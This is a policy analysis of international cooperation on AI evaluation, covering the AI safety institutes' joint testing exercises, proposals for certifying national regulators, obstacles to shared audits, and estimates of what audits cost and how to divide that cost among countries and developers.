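Governments have made most progress on AI through a network of their testing institutes, which they set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain also took over as coordinator after the meeting. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose companies make the best models with downloadable weights, is not a member.

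The new name reflects the network's narrower focus on how to measure AI systems. The network has no power to approve them. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Any government body would do the same, but this gives other members a reason to want the evidence behind an American verdict.

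Members have published three joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, the last in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
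| 2025, agents: leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | Behaviour in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| 2025, agents: hacking | Two unnamed open models | Ability to solve cybersecurity tasks | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |

In the first exercise, a rehearsal, the three teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how random and how long the model's answers could be, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They knew the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but they mainly wanted to see how their own choices affected the results.

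*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Of the two models tested, one answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to get around its safeguards. A Kenyan regulator that accepted an audit done only in English could therefore badly misjudge the risk in Kenya.

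The exercise also compared human graders with an AI grader. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Disagreements were most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The AI grader often passed these answers, while the humans failed them.

Local law caused a different problem. The Canadian team found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* could not test in Canada whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, so an answer that counts as a failure in one country may be lawful in another.

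The third exercise tested agents, and people disagreed more. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders could not always agree whether a task was harmful, such as when an agent sends someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. Sometimes two graders read the same record of an agent's actions and only one saw harm. Some graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked it "not applicable". The two AI graders disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and they were usually more lenient.

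The samples were also small, with only 156 tasks per model in each language. The two agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks. At a rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between languages could be due to chance. In the hacking tests, faults in the virtual computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, and may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

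These results support sharing methods and testing jointly, because the institutes found ambiguities that each might have missed alone. They also suggest that governments should not yet accept one another's passing results. Before relying on a foreign result, a regulator would need the model's answers and the graders' instructions to tell whether a 10-point difference came from the model or the graders. Because each institute mostly graded its own languages, the exercises provide less evidence of how often two institutes would reach the same verdict on the same evidence. A future exercise could measure this cheaply by having three institutes grade the same 500 answers without seeing one another's marks.

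None of the exercises was an audit, because the institutes examined only models. The American and British institutes had worked together on a commercial model before. In November 2024 they shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these as "separate but complementary tests".

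### What international declarations promise

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory could decide that outside testing is never appropriate without breaking its commitment, and the text gives no country a reason to accept another's tests. The promise to share alerts may be more useful, since a regulator that relies on a foreign audit needs to hear quickly when the audited model causes harm.

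Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments would still have to decide whether an international body should examine developers or the national authorities that supervise them.

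### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International governance of civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) favour having an international organisation examine governments. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. Each government would write the standards into its own law and enforce them on its own developers. Member countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the products contained AI or were made using it, and could also stop selling those countries the chips needed to train models.

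If international inspectors reviewed regulators, they would study each regulator's laws, staff and case files. They would not need a model's weights, so developers' secrets would stay in their home countries. The inspectors would also have far fewer organisations to visit than if they audited every developer.

In aviation, countries certify their own aircraft and pilots, and others accept the certificates if they meet international minimum standards. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits the national authorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses them itself. When it downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

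Regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the plane's second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded it the next day and European regulators the day after that, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The Europeans then did their own review before letting it fly again. Even a good regulator can be wrong about a particular product, so a country that accepts foreign decisions must keep the power to suspend an AI model itself, and enough expertise to know when to do so.

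The threat behind the proposal is also weakest against the countries that matter most. Most leading developers are American, and few governments could go without American models for long. Goods made with the help of AI would be even harder to stop, since customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a car part. Chip controls are more practical, but only the few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines can impose them.

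Later research raises a problem of fairness. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, including Trager, studied who controlled what in the network's three joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, graded answers in the second exercise and designed new tasks on fraud in the third, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. An international certifier could easily divide its work the same way, with a few rich countries writing the standards and all other countries facing the import ban.

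### What stands in the way

Secrecy will be the hardest obstacle to deep audits. A developer may refuse to show its weights to foreign officials, or its government may forbid the disclosure. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Export controls could also cut off a foreign auditor's access halfway through its work. In June, such controls led Anthropic to disable two models.

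Foreign governments can partly overcome this by checking the auditor, as the medical regulators do. A European official could watch an American team plan its tests, question staff and grade sample answers without ever seeing the weights. Secure enclaves would let foreign institutes test a model with their own secret questions, as Singapore's institute did with Google's Gemini. The United States could also exempt auditors approved by several governments from its export controls. None of this would help if the developer's own government wanted to hide a danger, for instance because its army used the model. Other countries would then have to rely on their own tests of whatever version they could obtain.

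*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions addressed the same four functions in similar terms but diverged in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. The EU's strictest duties normally start at 10²⁵ computing operations, while those in Illinois start above 10²⁶ and also depend on revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore need outside testing in the EU but no audit in Illinois.

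Governments can share audits without agreeing on these thresholds. An auditor can report its findings, such as the block rate for each version and language, separately from whether they satisfy a particular law. A common core with national additions, as in MDSAP, would cover most of the other differences. It would not cover all of them, because a country that treats emotional dependence on chatbots as a serious harm cannot assess that harm from an audit that did not examine it.

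Once countries accept one another's audits, a developer can choose the most lenient auditor. Suppose auditors in five countries would each wrongly pass a weak safeguard 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and the developer could keep trying until one passed it, the chance of a false pass would be 41%. The developer would then publish the passing report and withhold the others.

A shared register would stop developers from hiding audits they had abandoned or failed, because auditors would record each audit before it began and regulators could see the record. Governments could also approve auditors jointly, repeat a random sample of one another's tests, and suspend recognition of a country whose auditors repeatedly missed problems that others found. These checks work only if governments are willing to offend allies. Fixed rules for suspension would help, because officials would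 not have to decide each time whether to risk a dispute.

Countries without a developer have less to offer in return for access. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. A provider can withdraw free credits, or a foreign partner can choose a different subject next year. The study used published documents, so it may have missed informal influence, but the pattern also appeared in the network's joint tests.

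They argue that those given access should also control priorities, methods, publication and whether the work continues. The network could guarantee each member computing time and model access for several years, and let it publish without the sponsor's approval. A country could then rely on a foreign audit of the developer's security and management, and run its own tests in its own languages.

A country such as Kenya might not need full membership to benefit. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists seven affiliate members, including Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. A similar programme for AI could give affiliates the full reports as well as the certificates, since Kenya couldn't learn from a certificate alone whether anyone had tested a safeguard in Kiswahili. Small countries would also have more influence if they bargained together. A developer can ignore Kenya's demand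 for better Kiswahili tests more easily than the same demand from every East African government that buys its products.

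## Estimating the cost of oversight and dividing it

Six governments that share an audit of a chatbot avoid paying for the same work six times, but they have to agree on what the work costs and who pays. Nobody seems to have published the full cost of auditing a frontier developer, so anyone who wants an estimate has to piece it together from evaluators' budgets and the prices of individual tests.

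### Staff

AVERI does not carry out audits, but it hires from much the same pool as the organisations that do. Kahn reported that AVERI's $13 million goal would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, an AAL-2 audit taking four person-years would cost about $1.9 million in staff. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took about half a person-year, or roughly $245,000.

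This rate may be too low for engineers who could be building models instead. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that the organisation competes directly with AI companies for staff and that their rapidly rising pay makes recruiting harder. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than eight times its 2024 spending.

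Some useful work is much cheaper. METR's March test of Anthropic's internal monitoring took one employee three weeks, which would have cost about $27,000 at AVERI's rate.

The budgets of government AI institutes vary widely. Britain's institute, AISI, has £66 million a year, which pays for more than 100 technical staff as well as policy staff and outside research. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put the budget of the American institute, CAISI, at $11 million and set out a plan to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Congress had not approved the increase when they presented the plan in June. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million and considers it too small for the institute's tasks. Both institutes also do research and advise their governments, so dividing their budgets by the number of models tested would not give the price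 of an audit.

### Computing

Running standard tests is fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that testing one AI agent on eight common benchmarks cost a median of about $800 in model usage fees. An auditor who tested five versions of the chatbot, each with the filter on and off, and ran every combination five times would need 50 such rounds, at a total cost of about $40,000.

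*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the project that supplied most of those prices, reports that costs differ by orders of magnitude between benchmarks. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single run of one set of programming tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the cost of running models fell. Newer models and longer tasks use more computing, which can offset the savings from cheaper AI.

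Analysing the evidence can cost more than producing it. In METR's Hugging Face investigation, six days on site would have cost about $35,000 at AVERI's rate, compared with $400,000 for computing. The computing was probably the larger expense even if the team spent several more weeks writing the report. A customer would have paid $400,000 for the computing, but it probably cost OpenAI less to provide.

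Auditors also have to keep replacing their tests. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks it used to measure models' abilities took a human contractor eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. METR was therefore building longer ones. At the same wage, paying someone to attempt a 40-hour task for comparison costs five times as much as paying them to attempt an eight-hour one.

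### Costs without a published figure

Secure access has no published price. The auditor may need a locked room, monitored computers, secure enclaves and lawyers to negotiate the terms. It also has to protect its own systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one involving the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information.

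Developers also do not seem to publish how much staff time an audit takes. The roughly 15 interviews at Anthropic would have taken perhaps 30 hours if each lasted two hours. Finding records, explaining them and deciding what to redact probably took much longer.

Some evaluations involve no fee, which hides their cost. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, and Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR's donors paid for its staff, and Anthropic paid for its own employees' time.

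No one has measured the cost of supervising AI auditors because no dedicated supervisor exists yet. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board budgeted roughly $400 million for 2025, but it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. A small AI board with ten inspectors would cost about $4.6 million a year at AVERI's rate of about $460,000 per person, excluding legal and enforcement work.

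When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying an average high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would cost €3,000 to €7,500. That estimate covers products such as hiring software, which their own makers often check, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of examining a frontier developer.

| Part of the cost | Best available figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
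| Specialist staff | About $1.9 million for four person-years | Engineers may cost more |
| Computing | $40,000 for 50 rounds of common tests; $400,000 for one large investigation | Long tasks on the most expensive models |
| Secure access | None | Rooms, enclaves and legal work |
| Developer's own time | None | Preparing records and reviewing drafts |
| Supervision of auditors | None for AI | Nobody does this work yet |

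### When a shared audit saves money

Part of an audit, such as attacking the filter, is the same for every country. If this common part costs F, and each country's languages and legal requirements add v, then J countries that audit separately spend J(F + v). If they share the common part and spend C on coordination, the total is F + Jv + C. Sharing therefore saves (J − 1)F − C.

Suppose F is $4 million, v is $0.5 million, C is $1 million and six countries take part. Six separate audits would cost 6 × $4.5 million, or $27 million. One shared audit would cost $4 million + $3 million + $1 million, or $8 million. The known staff and computing costs of an AAL-2 audit come to about $2.3 million, so these figures include a large allowance for the parts that have no published price.

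A country has no financial reason to stay if its share of the $8 million bill exceeds the $4.5 million it would spend alone. That limit is about 56% of the bill. A country that paid half would owe $4 million and save $0.5 million by taking part. At 60%, it would owe $4.8 million and would spend less by leaving.

Smaller groups could also break away, so the shares must be set so that none of them would save money by leaving. Two countries working together would pay $6 million in total ($4 million + $1 million + $1 million), or $3 million each. If one member of the full group pays half the total and the other five pay $0.8 million each, no smaller group would save money by leaving.

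The saving depends heavily on how much of the work is common. If the common part cost only $0.5 million and each country's own part $4 million, six separate audits would still cost $27 million, but sharing would reduce the total only to $25.5 million, a saving that governments would be unlikely to think worth a treaty.

### What chemical regulators save

Chemical safety testing offers a measured example. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). If a laboratory tests a chemical using the OECD's guidelines and follows its rules on running studies and keeping records, governments in the system must accept the data, whichever participating country it comes from. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

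In 2019 the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimated that its chemicals programme saved €317.9 million a year and cost €8.4 million, a net saving of about €309.5 million. These figures cover the whole programme, including software for predicting toxicity and standard report formats, but at least €308 million of the gross saving comes from avoiding repeat tests through Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD).

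Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from pesticides. Companies introduced an average of 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each one cost about €21.5 million. Each reached an average of 3.5 regions, or 2.5 beyond the first. From a survey of companies, the OECD estimated that without its system, each further region would reject 35% of the test data and require new tests. The yearly saving on pesticides is therefore 11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 35%, or €206.9 million.

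The 35% rejection rate is the weakest number in this calculation because nobody can observe what regulators would do without the system. The companies that supplied the figure benefit from MAD, and the OECD was assessing its own programme. At a rejection rate of only 20%, the saving on pesticides would be €118 million. The OECD argues that 35% is cautious because governments would be unlikely to accept as much as 65% of data produced by unfamiliar methods. Even a much lower rejection rate would leave a saving many times larger than the programme's cost.

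More surprisingly, the only saving the OECD calculated for governments was €2.2 million a year from reusing one another's pesticide reviews, about a quarter of the programme's cost. Chemical companies received almost all the other savings. Governments may value other benefits, such as sparing an estimated 32,700 laboratory animals a year, but given how the savings are divided, it seems companies could reasonably pay for much of such a system.

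A country that uses another country's pesticide review still does almost half the work itself. Reviewing a new pesticide from scratch takes a government about 1.95 person-years, and using another country's review saves 1.02 of them. If the same were true of AI audits, each country's own part would be about $2.15 million of the $4.5 million, and the shared audit would cost about $16 million. That would save 40% compared with $27 million, rather than the 70% in the first illustration.

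AI regulators would find it harder than chemical regulators do to keep common tests up to date. The OECD published around 45 new guidelines for testing chemicals and 51 updated ones in roughly a decade. An AI developer may replace a chatbot's model within months, whereas a chemical does not change after a laboratory has tested it. The coordination cost C could therefore be a much larger share of the total cost for AI.

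### Ways to divide the bill

Equal shares are the simplest arrangement. In the first illustration, each of the six countries would pay $1.33 million. That is 12% of CAISI's $11 million budget, and a country with no institute could find it impossible to pay.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a scale of assessments to divide the cost of nuclear inspections among its members. It starts with the United Nations' scale, which depends mainly on national income, gives poor countries a discount and caps any country's share at 22%. The agency then adjusts that scale for its own membership. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. For decades the agency also shielded poorer members from part of the cost of inspections, and an AI scale could do the same for Kenya. But in a six-member group with one very large economy, that country's share could easily exceed 50%, so the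 scale would need a cap.

A levy puts most of the cost on the industry. The American accounting board charges listed companies according to their market value and exempts the smallest. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could sometimes pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. Suppose ten developers have combined revenue of $100 billion, and the common part and coordination cost $5 million per developer. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise the $50 million needed. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay $25 million, and one with $500 million would pay $250,000.

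If each developer instead paid a fee for its own audit, each would owe $5 million. This would be easy to administer, and a developer with disorganized records would bear the extra cost of examining them. The fees would still have to go through a common pool to keep the auditor independent.

Countries and companies can also contribute staff or computing. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British public computing, and a smaller country could supply translators or graders. Agreeing on what these contributions are worth is difficult. A company that gives an auditor $400,000 worth of access at list prices may spend much less than that to provide it, and a government may offer staff it wanted to train anyway. The group should set standard prices beforehand and keep enough cash to finish an audit if a contributor withdraws.

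| Method | Who would pay the $8 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each country pays $1.33 million | Heavy for small countries |
| Scale of assessments | A country with half the group's income pays $4 million | The largest payer gains influence |
| Levy on developers | Developers pay $5 million and each country pays $0.5 million | Needs a law to collect it |
| Fee per audit | The audited developer pays $5 million and each country pays $0.5 million | Heavy for small developers |
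| Staff or computing | Contributors supply work of an agreed value | Hard to price and easy to withdraw |

A levy on developers for the common work, with each country paying for its own additions, looks like the best combination. Developers would pay for a system that spares them repeated audits, and Kenya would keep control of its Kiswahili tests. Governments would have to collect the levy where developers sell their products, because otherwise the few countries that host developers would control most of the money. Governments would also need some public funds to audit models whose makers earn little, including makers that give their weights away.

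### Countries that wait for others to pay

The $4.5 million limit applies only to a country that would do its own audit if it left the group, and most would not. A country that left could read the published summary for free and pay $0.5 million for its own local tests, much less than the $1.33 million it would pay as an equal share.

If one country left for this reason, the other five would pay $1.5 million each. If another followed, the remaining four would pay $1.75 million each, and if only two were left, they would pay $3 million each. Each departure gives the next country a stronger reason to leave, so the shared audit could collapse even though all six would have been better off keeping it.

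The group could give the full report and a say in the choice of tests only to countries that pay. This would give countries a reason to contribute, but hiding a serious danger from the others would be hard to defend. Warnings should therefore be free, while members pay for detailed evidence and influence over the next audit. The levy avoids much of the problem, because a member would pay only the $0.5 million for local tests, which it would have spent even outside the group.

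Sometimes one country will pay for an audit regardless of what the others do, as the United States might for a model it considers a military threat. The others can then benefit without contributing, and the audit will still happen. However, it will cover the dangers that concern the United States and may ignore those that concern a country like Kenya.

### The influence of large payers

A country that pays half the bill can influence the group by threatening to leave. In the illustration, its departure would force the other five to raise their payments from $0.8 million to $1.5 million each, so they might accept a softer test to keep it in. If its share were capped at 22%, the others would already be paying about $1.25 million each, and its departure would raise this by only 20%. The cap increases the smaller members' annual payments but makes it much harder for the largest member to pressure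 them.

Holding a year's costs in reserve and fixing contributions for several years would also help. Votes on methods and findings should not depend on how much a member pays. The International Atomic Energy Agency can suspend the vote of a member that falls two years behind on its payments. AI regulators could copy this rule, but they should not let a country delay an audit by withholding its contribution.

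Private donors can gain similar influence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Evaluators also have different rules on money from people in the industry. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations from employees of frontier companies and gifts made at their direction, while AVERI has accepted money from current and former non-executive employees. METR's rule seems better suited to an organisation that judges those companies. But if the rule leaves an evaluator dependent on one foundation, a large change in that foundation's interests could harm the evaluator as much as displeasing a developer would.

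### The burden on small developers

A $5 million audit costs 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 1% for one with $500 million, and 10% for one with $50 million. The staff time needed to answer the auditor's questions is also a greater burden on a small company, which may have only one person who understands the filter being audited.

Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups unable to manage even a basic audit might abandon a product. They suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies whose risks do not justify the burden. They add that extending the audit requirement too fast could encourage auditors to produce many poor audits.

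A small company can still train a dangerous model, so size alone is a good reason for a discount but not for an exemption. The levy could pay for the whole audit of a small developer with a risky model, while a large company with a harmless one would pay into the fund but receive only a light check. The regulator would need to publish its exemptions, because a company could otherwise win one by lobbying.

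### When a second audit is worth paying for

If all six countries rely on one audit, they will all miss whatever it misses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that AI agents often ran into bugs in the tests or in the software connecting the model to them. Six separate teams might notice such a bug because their results differed, while a single shared team could easily mistake it for a weakness in the model and report that the model was safe.

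The OECD's calculation counts every avoided test as a saving but assigns no value to the chance that another laboratory would have caught an error. This may be reasonable for a routine test with a well-established method, but few AI tests are like that.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chatbot has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage unless an auditor found it. If one audit misses such flaws 20% of the time, the remaining expected loss is 5% × 20% × $1 billion, or $10 million. A second, independent audit with the same error rate would reduce it to $2 million. This saves $8 million, twice the $4 million cost of repeating the common part. A third audit would save a further $1.6 million, less than it would cost. These figures assume that the developer fixes every flaw the auditors find.

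Real audits are never fully independent, because the auditors read the same papers and may use the same tests. Two auditors who run the same list of dangerous questions provide little more protection than one. In this example, the second audit stops being worth $4 million if it misses more than 60% of the flaws the first one missed. Governments should therefore spend the money on a team that uses different methods and has not seen the first team's conclusions.

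With a second audit of the common part, the six countries would spend about $12 million, still less than half the cost of auditing separately. They could save more by having the second team examine only the claims where an error would do the most harm, such as the one about biological weapons.
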